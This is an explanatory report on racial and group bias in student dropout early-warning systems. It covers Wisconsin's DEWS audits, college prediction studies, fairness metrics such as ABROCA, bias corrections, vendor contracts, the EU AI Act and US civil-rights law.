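At a given precision and recall, a higher base rate of failure raises the false-alarm rate, which is the share of successful students wrongly flagged. The system catches more failing students and so raises more false alarms, while the group has fewer successful students. If two groups have the same precision and recall, their false-alarm rates can match only if their base rates match, or if the system raises no false alarms or catches no failing students.

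A developer could require a false-alarm rate of 7% in both groups. If the system still correctly flagged 125 students in the first group, it could raise only 56 false alarms there. About 69% of the flagged students in that group would have the bad outcome, compared with 30% in the other group, so the same flag would indicate very different levels of risk. In practice, the developer would probably have to set a stricter cut-off for the first group, which would leave more of its struggling students unflagged.

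### Two audits of DEWS

The Markup published its investigation of DEWS in April 2023, after examining unpublished research by Wisconsin's education department and ten years of district-level data. Its *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* reports that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time, and wrong "at significantly greater rates" for Black and Hispanic students than for white students. It adds that the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair.

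Todd Feathers, who wrote the investigation, attributed the number of errors to the department's decision to accept many false alarms in order to capture all the students who would drop out (interview in PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System*, 2023). DEWS fell well short of that goal, with a recall of only about 50% for the red label.

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether a score meant the same thing for different groups of pupils, with lower scores indicating higher risk. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, white pupils scored about 0.35 and non-white pupils about 0.6. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would therefore reach the white pupils first, although both groups were equally likely to graduate. They found a similar pattern for pupils with disabilities and for those who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, whom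 the counsellor would reach later than classmates at equal risk.

DEWS underestimated white pupils' chances of graduating more than any other group's, an error that would have given white pupils higher priority for help. In one sense, then, the scores were more accurate for the pupils who would have had lower priority as a result.

Scores of 0.35 and 0.6 are both well inside the red band, so a school that treated all red pupils alike would not have noticed this gap. But the gap existed across the whole range of scores, including at the cut-off. Non-white pupils who just missed the red label were, on average, at higher risk than white pupils who just received it.

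Both audits can be right, as a hypothetical example shows. A system rates 1,000 white pupils and 1,000 Black pupils as either high risk or low risk. It flags 100 white pupils as high risk, of whom 80 graduate, as do 870 of the other 900. It flags 400 Black pupils, of whom 260 graduate, as do 540 of the other 600. The false-alarm rate, meaning the share of graduates who were flagged, is 8% for white pupils (80 of 950) and about 33% for Black pupils (260 of 800). Among flagged pupils, 35% of Black pupils fail to graduate, compared with 20% of white pupils. A school with too few places for everyone flagged would do most good by starting with the Black pupils.

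The two findings are easiest to reconcile if The Markup's comparison refers to the false-alarm rate. The phrase "wrong at greater rates" could also mean that a larger share of flagged Black and Hispanic pupils graduated, but that would be hard to reconcile with Perdomo and colleagues' finding that white pupils graduated more often than non-white pupils with the same score. The groups also differ slightly, since Perdomo and colleagues' non-white category included Asian, Native American and multiracial pupils as well.

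The department rejected the charge of racism. "It's math that reflects our systems," its spokesperson Abigail Swetz wrote to The Markup, adding that the department needed tools like DEWS because the school system was systemically racist. After further questions, she replied that the reporters had a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the system but did not say what they had misunderstood. In a statement to PBS Wisconsin, the department agreed that people should worry about how labels affect pupils but said that schools had to identify pupils to help them.

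The reply partly answers The Markup's finding. Where graduation rates are this unequal, a useful system will almost certainly raise more false alarms in the group that graduates less often. But the reply does not answer Perdomo and colleagues, because unequal graduation rates don't require the same score to mean different things for different groups. Perdomo and colleagues argue that institutions should correct such disparities when they train a model.

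By September 2023 the department's tone had changed. In *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, García Mathewson's follow-up to the investigation, a spokesperson said the department had heard concerns for some time, was studying its early-warning systems and was considering changes. It paused DEWS the next month. The article also quotes Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, who said labelling pupils could violate their civil rights if the label brought stigma without a demonstrable benefit, such as a higher graduation rate.

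### A national sample of college students

Most audits of college predictions have measured false alarms, and most have found more of them among students from racial minorities. The audit with the broadest sample is *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used a federal study of 15,244 Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002, kept those who went on to a four-year college, and predicted who would have a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to finish high school. The 27 predictors included grades, family background, demographic characteristics and facts about the student's high school. The researchers trained four common types of model on 80% of the students, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 30 random splits. The models averaged 77% accuracy.

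The table shows the results for the random forest. "Flagged" means the model predicted that the student would not get a degree.

| Group | Earned a degree | Flagged | False-alarm rate | Missed-student rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 11% | 6% | 73% |
| White | 72% | 16% | 12% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 39% | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 56% | 40% | 19% | 33% |

Asian and white students graduated at nearly the same rate, and the rate for Hispanic students was nine percentage points lower than for white students. The gap in flags was much wider: the model flagged Hispanic students more than twice as often as white students. It underestimated the chances of Black and Hispanic students who succeeded and overestimated the chances of white and Asian students who did not.

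Gándara and colleagues describe the models as less accurate for Black and Hispanic students, but the random forest's figures, combined with each group's graduation rate, imply that it was right about roughly three-quarters of the students in all four groups. The kind of mistake it made differed between groups. Its flags were more reliable for Black students than for white students. About three-quarters of the flagged Black students did not earn a degree, compared with fewer than two-thirds of the flagged white students.

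Which students these errors harm depends on how a college uses the predictions. If it used them in admissions, Black and Hispanic students who would have succeeded would lose places they deserved. If it used them to offer tutoring, the model would miss about two-thirds of the white students who needed it. Gándara and colleagues point out that a model that predicts worse outcomes for minority students is unfair by the test of equal flag rates, but could direct financial aid to students who are more sensitive to the price of college, which might be justified.

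The researchers also found that the gaps for smaller groups varied much more from one random split of the data to the next, so the treatment of a Black student depended more on which other students happened to be in the training data. When they merged Black, Hispanic and multiracial students into one disadvantaged group, as many audits do, the merged figures hid differences between these students. The models were generally more unfair to Black students than to Hispanic ones. The researchers built their own models and trained them on data from people who are now about forty, so the exact rates may not apply to any system that colleges use today.

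Other audits have found errors in the same direction. Gándara and colleagues reviewed earlier audits, which used administrative records from different universities, and most reported more false alarms for at least one minority group. One of these, by Yu, Li, Fischer and others in 2020, compared types of data and found this pattern with every type except counts of clicks on the course website. The results for other fairness measures were more mixed.

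### Virginia's community colleges

Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, reached the opposite conclusion about who would go without help. They built two logistic regression models from the records of Virginia's community colleges, which offer two-year degrees and shorter certificates. Logistic regression gives each predictor a weight and turns the weighted total into a probability. Neither model used race. The models scored the chance of success, so a college would treat the students with the lowest scores as at risk.

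| | Course model | Degree model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | Grade of C or better | Degree or certificate within six years |
| Predictors | 287 | 294 |
| Tested on | 754,209 course enrolments in 2019 | 62,618 students who entered in 2012–13 |
| Success rate, white students | 79.8% | 39.2% |
| Success rate, Black students | 69.4% | 22.4% |
| Success rate in the lowest 30% of scores, white students | 53.8% | 4.1% |
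| Success rate in the lowest 30% of scores, Black students | 47.2% | 3.4% |

The last two rows matter most. If a college offered tutoring to the 30% of students with the lowest scores in the course model, the Black students on its list would be more likely to fail than the white students on it. Some Black students just above the cut-off would not be offered tutoring, even though they would be at least as likely to fail as white students just below it.

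To measure this effect, Bird and colleagues ran a simulation used in an earlier study of American health care. They started with a list of all students who scored below a cut-off. If the Black students on it had a lower success rate than the white students, they added the Black student with the next-lowest score and removed the white student with the highest score on the list. They repeated this swap until the success rates were equal. When the cut-off selected the lowest tenth of course scores, the final list had 23% more Black students and 14% fewer white students than the original list. It included 17.3% of all Black students, up from 14.1%. A college could not run this procedure in advance because it requires knowing who will pass.

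The course model showed a similar gap at every cut-off tested. In the degree model, the gap was nearly four times as large for the lowest tenth of scores as for the lowest half, where correcting the list would have raised the number of Black students on it by only 4.4%. In the later journal version, *Are algorithms biased in education?* (Bird, Castleman and Song, 2025), the degree model's ratio was more than five, and the course model showed the reverse pattern. The main finding, that fewer Black students near the cut-off would get help than their risk warranted, held in both versions.

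Their data also produced the usual result when they used the usual measures. The model identified 52% of the white students who did not pass a course, and its recall was 15% higher for Black students. Its precision was also higher for Black students. They write that if they had used false-positive rates, they too would have concluded that the model overestimated Black students' risk. The disagreement between the Wisconsin audits therefore also appeared within this one paper, on a single set of predictions.

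Bird and colleagues give calibration priority because a college with limited money has to decide who gets the last few places. They cite 2016 work by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan showing that reducing one kind of bias often increases another, so an auditor has to choose which to prioritise. Putting calibration first makes sense where a flag brings help. The same gap would have the opposite effect if a college used the degree model to pick students for an honours programme, because Black students would then get places ahead of white students with better prospects.

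They then tested several explanations for the gap:

- **Too few Black students in the training data.** They cut the number of other students until the two groups were the same size. The gap in the course model hardly moved, and in the degree model it grew for the riskiest students.
- **Different choices of course.** If Black students tended to take harder courses, a pass would mean something different for them. But models built separately for the five most popular courses and the five most popular degree programmes did not consistently shrink the gap.
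- **Shorter records.** Black students were more likely to be in their first term, by 17% in the course data and 25% in the degree data. A first-term student has no college grades or credits for a model to use. The gap among first-term students was more than double the gap among returning students.
- **Less informative records.** Even models trained only on Black students generally fitted their outcomes less well than models trained only on white students fitted theirs. The AUC of the main models was also lower for Black students, by 3% for courses and 1.5% for degrees.

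A simple mechanism probably connects the last two explanations. A model with little information about a student has to give a score near the average for all students, which was about 76% in the course data. That is too high for a typical Black student and too low for a typical white student. As grades and credits accumulate, the model can use them instead, and the gap narrows. Bird and colleagues suggest that high school transcripts or surveys of new students might supply some of the missing information.

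The mechanism can't fully explain the Wisconsin results. DEWS did use race, which allowed it to adjust for different group averages, yet its scores still favoured white pupils when prioritising who should get help. A model may be unequally calibrated across groups whether or not it uses race.

### ABROCA and the trouble with small groups

All the error rates above depend on where a school sets its cut-off. To avoid choosing one, many researchers use a measure called ABROCA, the "absolute between-ROC area", which Gardner, Brooks and Baker proposed in 2019. The ROC curve is the curve in "area under the curve", or AUC. The auditor draws one for each group and measures the area between them:

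ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC₁(x) − ROC₂(x)| dx,

where x is the false-alarm rate and ROC₁(x) is the recall that the model achieves for group 1 at that rate. Zero means that the curves are identical.

ABROCA takes the absolute value of the gap between the two groups' ROC curves at each point, so differences in opposite directions add up. Subtracting one group's AUC from the other's is easier but can hide these differences. If a model ranks the highest-risk students better in one group and middling students better in the other, the curves cross and the differences can cancel out, leaving the AUCs equal.

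Because ABROCA uses the absolute value, it also doesn't show which group the model works worse for. A more basic limit is that each curve depends only on how the model ranks students within one group. If Wisconsin had lowered every white student's score by the same amount, white students would have moved up the queue for help, but neither curve would have changed. ABROCA would therefore miss the kind of unfairness that Perdomo and colleagues found.

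Chance can also inflate ABROCA. Borchers and Baker simulated two groups for which a model worked equally well, with an AUC of 0.8 in both, so the true ABROCA was zero. Over 1,000 runs of each simulation, the median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 students in the test data, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. Two curves drawn from limited data will always differ a little, and since ABROCA can't be negative, these random differences always add to it. With 100 students, the range that held 95% of the results started at 0.03, so a researcher could easily report bias in a model that had none. The distortion was worse when one group was much smaller than the other or the outcome was rare, both of which are normal in dropout data.

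Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, proposed a way to tell bias from chance. The auditor randomly shuffles the group labels many times and calculates ABROCA after each shuffle. If the ABROCA for the real labels is larger than at least 95% of the values from the shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The test avoids many false alarms, but it often misses real bias. In Borchers's simulations with two groups of 500 students, it had the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference only when the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1, a large gap (for example, 0.8 versus 0.7). Even 2,000 students were too few for a difference of 0.05. When 90% of the students belonged to one group, or 90% had the same outcome, 2,000 were too few to detect even a 0.1 difference reliably.

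### Findings of little bias, and newer audits

Those results make it hard to interpret audits that find a model fair. Borchers notes that earlier researchers who declared a model fair typically did not check whether they had enough students to detect a difference. A model could work much less well for one group even if a comparison based on a few hundred students shows no significant gap.

Some audits, however, have reported near-equal performance across groups. Borchers and Baker cite a 2024 audit by Zambrano, Zhang and Baker that compared students by race, gender, income, special educational needs and whether they were learning English. It examined models that use a student's recent answers to estimate whether the student has learned a skill or is answering carelessly. These estimates are much more immediate than a forecast of graduation several years away, so the result is encouraging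 for such models but weak evidence about early-warning systems. Borchers and Baker also discuss a 2021 paper by Jiang and Pardos, which identified the fairest of several grade-prediction models across ethnic groups but did not assess whether that model was fair enough.

By contrast, the review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an audit of three models that predicted dropout from online learning and updated the risk after each action a student took during a session. All three showed notable bias when the auditors compared students by gender, parents' education, first language and reading environment at home. American audits mostly concentrate on race and rarely make the last three comparisons. However, dropping out of an online session is a much smaller event than leaving school, and models that predict it may err in different ways.

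A British study reports a much smaller figure, but it measures something different. Da Silva, Eicher and Longo (2026), in *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data*, used 32,593 enrolments at the Open University to estimate each student's weekly risk of withdrawing. They then simulated a rule that offered two weeks of support to any student who had been inactive online for a week. The rule changed the gap in predicted retention between men and women, and between disabled and other students, by only about 0.05 percentage points. But the researchers assumed the support's effect instead of measuring it, and they did not compare false alarms or missed students across groups. The small change also doesn't show how large the gaps were to begin with. The researchers present the figure to demonstrate that their monitoring tool works, and it should not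 be taken as a finding that the predictions are fair.

McConvey and colleagues point out that a college that buys a system from a vendor can't see why the model gave a student a particular score, ask about it, or change how the model scores students. It can still run a useful audit. Bird and colleagues note that most of their results required only students' predicted scores and eventual outcomes, not access to the model, and they suggest that colleges ask vendors for the raw scores. A college that also knows its students' race or disability status could then check whether students from different groups with the same score succeed equally often. A list of red and green names would not be enough, because each colour covers a wide range of scores.

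## Attempts to correct biased scores

An audit may show that a system misses more struggling students in one group than in another, or that the same score means different things for different groups. Developers can try to correct this in the training data, in the model during fitting, or in the scores and cut-offs afterwards. A school or college that buys its system usually controls only the scores and cut-offs.

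### Three places to intervene

One option is to reweight the training data, so that some past students count for more than others. Suppose 60% of all past students graduated, but only 40% of those in a group that makes up a fifth of the records. The group's graduates make up 8% of the records but would make up 12% if the group had graduated at the average rate, so the developer counts each of them one and a half times. The group's non-graduates make up 12% of the records instead of 8%, so each counts as two-thirds of a student. After a small adjustment in the other direction for everyone else, the model learns from data in which all groups graduate equally often. If the original gap came from unfair grading, this may make the scores more accurate. If the gap was real, the model will understate the group's risk.

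A developer can instead constrain the model. An algorithm normally searches for the settings that produce the smallest errors on past students. The developer adds something else for it to minimise, such as the difference between two groups' false-alarm rates:

total penalty = prediction error + λ × gap between groups.

When λ is 0, the gap does not affect the result. The higher the developer sets λ, the more accuracy the algorithm gives up to shrink the gap.

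The remaining option is to keep the model as it is and change its output, by raising or lowering scores, reversing some predictions or setting a different cut-off for each group. Gándara and colleagues built their own models, so they could have made corrections at any stage. They tried two corrections to the data and two to the training, but none to the output. They said output corrections often give worse results, and they thought schools would be less likely to accept predictions changed after the model made them.

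### What a separate cut-off costs

In the following example, two groups of 100 students have accurate risk scores, meaning that 70% of the students with a score of 70% fail, and the same holds for the other scores in the table.

| Risk score | Group A students | Of these, fail | Group B students | Of these, fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 20 | 6 |
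| 10% | 50 | 5 | 60 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 32 | 100 | 24 |

With a single cut-off of 50% risk, the school flags 40 students in group A and 20 in group B. It misses 8 of the 32 students who fail in group A (25%) and 12 of the 24 in group B (50%). Lowering group B's cut-off to 30% reduces its misses to 6, also 25%, but adds 14 false alarms and raises the group's false-alarm rate from 11% to 29%. The school also then treats students with the same 30% risk differently, flagging them in group B but not in group A.

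The lower cut-off lengthens the list from 60 students to 80. If the school can help only 60, it has to take the extra 20 places from the group A students with a 50% risk. It would then reach six more failing students in group B and ten fewer in group A.

Separate cut-offs are easier to defend when the scores are wrong. In Wisconsin, white pupils who scored about 0.35 were as likely to graduate as non-white pupils who scored about 0.6. Cut-offs of 0.35 for white pupils and 0.6 for non-white pupils would have treated those pupils alike, and nobody would have lost a place to a pupil at lower risk.

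### Six corrections at an Ontario college

McConvey and colleagues tested what a college can achieve when it can change only a model's output. The Ontario college they studied had bought a platform that builds models automatically. Staff at the college could see little of how the platform prepared the data and could not change the algorithms it used. The researchers could not experiment on the live system, so they trained a gradient-boosting model on the college's records as a replica and treated it as if it belonged to a vendor.

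The researchers started with 875,697 records from 2008 to 2023, one for each student in each semester, and kept the 168,550 from students' first semester. The model used 46 facts available at enrolment, such as high school marks, programme, postcode and age, to predict whether a student would finish within the allowed time. They trained separate models for domestic and international students, as the college does, and held back 42,138 records for the final test. The AUC was 0.86.

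Before trying any correction, the researchers calibrated the scores separately for domestic and international students. This routine step made the scores more trustworthy but shortened the list of flagged students. The system then missed 44% of struggling domestic students, up from 37%, and 56% of struggling international students, up from 41%.

They then applied six published methods, adapted so that none needed access to the model. They dropped a seventh because it works only for two groups and would have taken months of computing for a single comparison. In their paper, "predicted to succeed" is the positive result, so its rates for domestic and international students are given in the table as false alarms and missed students.

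| Correction | Domestic: flagged | False-alarm rate | Missed-student rate | International: flagged | False-alarm rate | Missed-student rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (calibrated scores) | 24% | 8% | 44% | 8% | 2% | 56% |
| One retuned cut-off for everyone (GetFair) | 21% | 5% | 50% | 8% | 2% | 56% |
| A separate adjustment model for each group (decoupled classifiers) | 24% | 8% | 44% | 8% | 2% | 56% |
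| Relabelling borderline students (reject option) | 29% | 12% | 38% | 8% | 2% | 58% |
| Reversing predictions with high bias scores (MBS) | 24% | 8% | 44% | 9% | 2% | 55% |
| Replacing predictions that seem to depend on group (bias mitigation) | 24% | 8% | 44% | 4% | 1% | 77% |
| Equal flag rates (GBCP) | 53% | 37% | 16% | 56% | 50% | 9% |

The rates imply that about 34% of domestic students and 16% of international students did not finish. International students were therefore at lower risk on average, but those who struggled were more likely to go unnoticed.

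The bias-mitigation method made this worse, raising the missed-student rate for international students from 56.3% to 77.3%. It uses a second model to estimate how a student's prediction would change if the student belonged to the other group, then corrects predictions in the disadvantaged group that seem to depend heavily on group membership. The researchers had defined the disadvantaged group as the smaller one, which was international students, although the model already scored them as more likely to succeed. The method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and removed the flag each time. Based on the paper's rates, roughly 580 of these students did not finish.

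The reject option used the same rule about group size. Among students whose predicted chance of success lies between 40% and 60%, it relabels those in the disadvantaged group as likely to succeed and the rest as at risk. It therefore cleared borderline international students and flagged borderline domestic ones, which widened the gap in flag rates from 16 percentage points to about 21.

The researchers reran both methods with domestic students as the disadvantaged group, because their predicted success rate was lower. The reject option then narrowed the gap in flag rates to 8.6 points, but its missed-student rate for domestic students rose from 44% to 50%. The bias-mitigation method changed no predictions.

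Both methods treat a prediction of success as the favorable outcome, which makes sense for decisions about loans or college admission. But in an early-warning system, students predicted to succeed are taken off the list for help, so even a correction aimed at the right group can hurt its struggling members.

McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases in which the measures on a dashboard improve while the errors that students experience persist or get worse. The clearest case was a correction for gender. Before the correction, the false-alarm rate was 3% for women and 7% for men. The MBS method brought both below 1% by removing most of the flags. Anyone checking only false alarms would see near-perfect equality, but the share of struggling students missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men.

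Forcing equal flag rates, by contrast, caught most of the students who did not finish, but it flagged more than half of all students, including half of the international students who went on to succeed. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. The list was this long because the researchers chose a 50% target. A target of about 18% would have kept the list the same length as before, while finding more of the struggling international students and fewer of the struggling domestic ones.

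No method reliably helped the 42 students in the test set whose gender the college recorded as unknown, a category that includes both non-binary students and students with missing data. Before any correction, the system had flagged 6 of the 18 who succeeded, a false-alarm rate of 33%. With so few students, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 57%.

The study covers one college and a simulated vendor, and the researchers could not check whether their replica's predictions match those of the live system. They used only data from enrolment, so systems that add attendance or term grades may behave differently, and they had no data on race or disability. They also chose the group-size rule themselves when adapting the two methods, so the results for international students show the danger of a bad default more than a flaw in every version of the method. Colleges still face that danger,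 because they may not be able to see which group a purchased correction tool treats as disadvantaged.

### Corrections with full access to the model

Developers who control a model can compare several corrections and measure the drawbacks of each. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026) did this in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* for adaptive tutors, programs that choose a student's next exercise. One of their models predicted whether a student would answer the next question correctly. When they erased information about students' groups from the model's internal state, most of the gap between groups in its predictions remained, partly because the model also used the skill that the next question tested. When they corrected the final predictions instead, the gap disappeared.

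The correction raised the model's Brier score by 0.021 on average. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. Lower is better, and a model that always predicted 50% would score 0.25. On data from the mathematics platform Eedi, the researchers could estimate the increase in advance, and in four of five tests the smaller gap carried over to classes not used to design the correction.

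This is a better result than any in Ontario, although the correction that worked was also a change to the output. Access to the model may have helped mainly because it let the researchers test the alternatives, but access does not guarantee success. Hounzinhin and colleagues cite an earlier audit of models trained on Eedi data, where a bias linked to students' social background persisted despite both reweighting and a constraint during training.

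They also give the lowest possible cost of removing a gap between two groups from a model that does not use group membership directly:

minimum extra error = p₀ × p₁ × Δ² / R².

Here p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of all students, Δ is the gap between the groups' average predictions in the best model, and R² measures, from 0 to 1, how well the model's other information identifies a student's group. With two equal groups, a gap of 10 percentage points and an R² of 0.1, the minimum is 0.25 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.025. With an R² of 0.5, it falls to 0.005. The minimum is higher when the other information identifies the group poorly, because the correction then has to distort many individual predictions to bring the two averages together.

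Hounzinhin and colleagues doubt that developers should remove a real gap between groups from a model's predictions. If one group is behind and the model predicts equal success, it will overestimate that group's chances and underestimate the other's. A tutoring system that offers help when predicted success is low would offer less help to the students who are behind. An early-warning system with the same correction would flag fewer of them. For a system meant to direct help, it makes more sense to correct scores only until they match each group's actual risk.

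### What vendors disclose and contracts allow

Few schools can make that correction themselves. According to McConvey and colleagues, colleges obtain early-warning systems in two main ways. Some buy a finished platform, such as EAB's Navigate360 or Civitas Learning, which delivers predictions without involving the college in building the model. Others buy a tool such as DataRobot, which automatically chooses and trains a model on the college's data. The Ontario college used the second approach, and the staff responsible for the model could try to improve it only by adding new kinds of data.

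Under a typical contract, a college chooses what data to send the vendor and gets scores back, but it may not inspect or change the model's training or internal settings. The college cannot reliably correct bias by changing the data, because it cannot see how the model works and so cannot predict how the scores will change. Vendors often cite trade secrets when clients ask how a model works. Some contracts include a right to audit, but technical complexity and uncooperative vendors can make that right useless.

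A single college also has little bargaining power in a market with few large suppliers. It can still decide what its own staff see, as Texas A&M did when it took EAB's risk scores off advisers' dashboards. McConvey and colleagues suggest that colleges write stronger terms into their contracts, including disclosure of who was in the training data and which variables the vendor chose, regular audits, penalties if gaps between groups exceed an agreed limit, and a right to have the model retrained when the student population changes.

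School districts may find such terms even harder to negotiate. Many lack the capacity to evaluate vendors' claims or secure contracts that protect against bias, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026). The memo proposes that states set common rules for buying AI, require impact assessments for high-risk systems and give districts technical help. A state could negotiate for hundreds of districts at once, which would address their lack of both bargaining power and expertise.

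### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. In education, these are systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should receive or detect cheating in tests. The list does not mention predicting dropout, so whether an early-warning system counts as high-risk depends on what a school does with the scores.

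The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify automated grading as high-risk if the grades affect a student's final result. They exclude "learning analytics platforms" that track engagement and progress and give teachers insights, because these generally do not make final decisions about a student's education. A list of names that prompts a phone call home seems to fall under this exclusion. Using the same scores to decide who moves up to a harder course or enters a special education programme would probably be high-risk. The draft classifies placement tools as high-risk even though teachers can overrule them.

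A vendor could not avoid this by selling the risk model and the placement tool separately. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026) explains that the draft counts several systems as one if their outputs feed into a single decision. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never one that profiles people, according to the text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. Scoring an individual student's likelihood of failing is almost certainly profiling.

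Schools that use a high-risk system must provide human oversight, monitor the system, assess its effect on fundamental rights and, for some decisions, give the person affected an explanation. Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a school can also take on the vendor's duties if it repurposes a bought system for a high-risk use. A college that began to use an engagement dashboard for course placement could therefore become responsible for a model its contract forbids it to inspect.

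None of the duties for high-risk systems apply yet. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education and the other listed uses, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated by its research service in October 2026. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards were late, and only one had appeared by October. Article 111 of the Act sets a final date of 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities.

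The Commission's interpretation could also change. It took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026 and has set no formal date for adopting it. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's page *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, even the final version will not bind the courts, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

### Civil-rights law in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law on AI in schools, but older civil-rights laws apply to any tool a school uses. In schools that receive federal money, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour or national origin, Title IX based on sex, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act based on disability. The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act entitles children with disabilities to a suitable education. The Federation of American Scientists warns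 in its memo that AI systems that affect discipline, eligibility or monitoring may fall under these laws, particularly where biased historical data lead to unequal results.

A family would find it hard to sue over unequal results alone, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. Federal agencies had more freedom to act on unequal effects, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give such cases low priority. An audit like those in Wisconsin might therefore embarrass an education department without giving pupils a strong legal claim.

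Correcting biased scores can itself create a legal risk. Setting a separate cut-off for Black students, even to give them more help, treats students differently because of their race, which Title VI restricts. According to McConvey and colleagues, Canadian law is more permissive because its human-rights rules allow institutions to use demographic data to promote equity. An American school that found the same miscalibration as in Wisconsin would probably face less legal risk if it improved the model's data than if it set cut-offs by race.

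## Deciding who gets help: cut-offs, scarce places and funding

A school with accurate and fair risk scores still has to choose the score at which help starts, and that choice usually depends on the number of places. A student with a 40% risk will get a tutor if the school can tutor half the class, but probably won't if it can tutor only six students.

### Setting the cut-off

Suppose a high school has 400 ninth-graders and 50 places in a tutoring programme. Staff rank the students by predicted risk of failing and give the places to the 50 at highest risk, so the fiftieth student's risk becomes the cut-off. If the cut-off is 34% one year and rises to 41% the next because more students are struggling, a student with a 38% risk would get a tutor in the first year but not in the second.

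A cut-off that stays the same every year avoids this problem but makes the length of the list unpredictable. Wisconsin used a fixed cut-off for DEWS and advised, but did not require, schools to deal with pupils rated red before those rated yellow. A school with 30 pupils rated red and time for only 10 still had to decide which of them to help.

If a school has enough places, it can set the cut-off by cost instead. Help is worth giving when

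gain in the chance of success × value of a success > cost of the help.

A single cut-off for every kind of help makes little sense because some kinds cost much more than others. If tutoring costs $1,000 a student and a district would pay $20,000 for one more graduate, tutoring is worth the money only if it raises a student's chance of graduating by more than 5 percentage points. For a $10 phone call, the threshold is 0.05 points. A school might therefore phone the families of all students above a 15% risk and keep its tutors for those above 40%.

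### Why the riskiest students may not gain most

The formula includes how much a student would gain from help, but an early-warning system predicts only the student's risk of failing without that help, or with whatever help past students got. Ranking students by risk therefore makes the best use of limited places only if the students at highest risk also gain the most.

| | Students at 60% risk | Students at 30% risk |
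|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without help | 40% | 70% |
| Chance of success with help | 42% | 80% |
| Extra successes from 50 places | 1 | 5 |

Ranking students by risk can send scarce help to those who would benefit less from it. An hour of tutoring a week may do little for a student who has lost their home and missed 40 days of school, but a lot for one who is failing only algebra. In an invented but plausible example, a school gives all 50 tutoring places to its highest-risk students and helps one extra student succeed, when giving the places to a lower-risk group would have helped five.

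The pattern could also run the other way. A student's risk of failing is the most that help can add to their chance of passing, so a student with a 3% risk can gain at most 3 percentage points. Schools can therefore use risk to rule out students who would almost certainly pass without help, but not to rank the rest by how much they would benefit.

To rank students by how much they would benefit from help, a school would need to know how similar students did with and without it, ideally from a randomised trial large enough to compare different kinds of students. Few schools have such evidence. A school may also reasonably prefer to help the worst-off students even if they gain less, though in this example that would mean four fewer successes.

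Some evidence from Nevada suggests that the pupils most at risk may not be those who benefit most from help. The state uses a prediction of graduation to class about a fifth of its pupils as "at-risk". Separately, it gives extra support to schools with its lowest rating, one star out of five. In *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, a report by the research organisation WestEd, Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025) compared schools just below and just above the one-star threshold. In Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, the one-star rating and the support that came with it raised mathematics scores by 0.33 standard deviations for all pupils, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. For at-risk pupils the gain was 0.20. In English, the gains were 0.29 for all pupils and 0.08 for at-risk pupils, though the 0.08 gain could easily be due to chance.

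The evidence is suggestive at best. The mathematics gain for at-risk pupils met only a loose threshold for statistical significance, and the report gives no test of whether the two groups' gains really differed. The report gives two possible explanations. At-risk pupils may respond less to whole-school programmes, or they may already get intensive help wherever they go to school, so the extra support adds less. If the second explanation is right, these pupils do benefit from help but have already had some of it.

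### Choosing schools instead of pupils

A very precise ranking of pupils by risk may be of little use if nobody knows which pupils gain most from help. Perdomo and colleagues pursue this argument in the second half of their Wisconsin paper, where they ask whether the state needed individual scores at all.

The researchers trained two gradient-boosting models on about 160,000 of the eighth-graders whose outcomes they knew. One model used all the available data, including each pupil's test scores, attendance and race. The other used only facts about the pupil's surroundings, such as the size of the year group, the school's average mathematics score, and the district's spending per pupil and median income. They then used each model to rank the remaining pupils, roughly 40,000, and looked at the 11% with the lowest predicted chance of graduating, the same share that DEWS rated red.

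| The lowest 11% | Individual and school data | School and district data only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Average test scores, in standard deviations below the mean | 1.1 | 0.7 |

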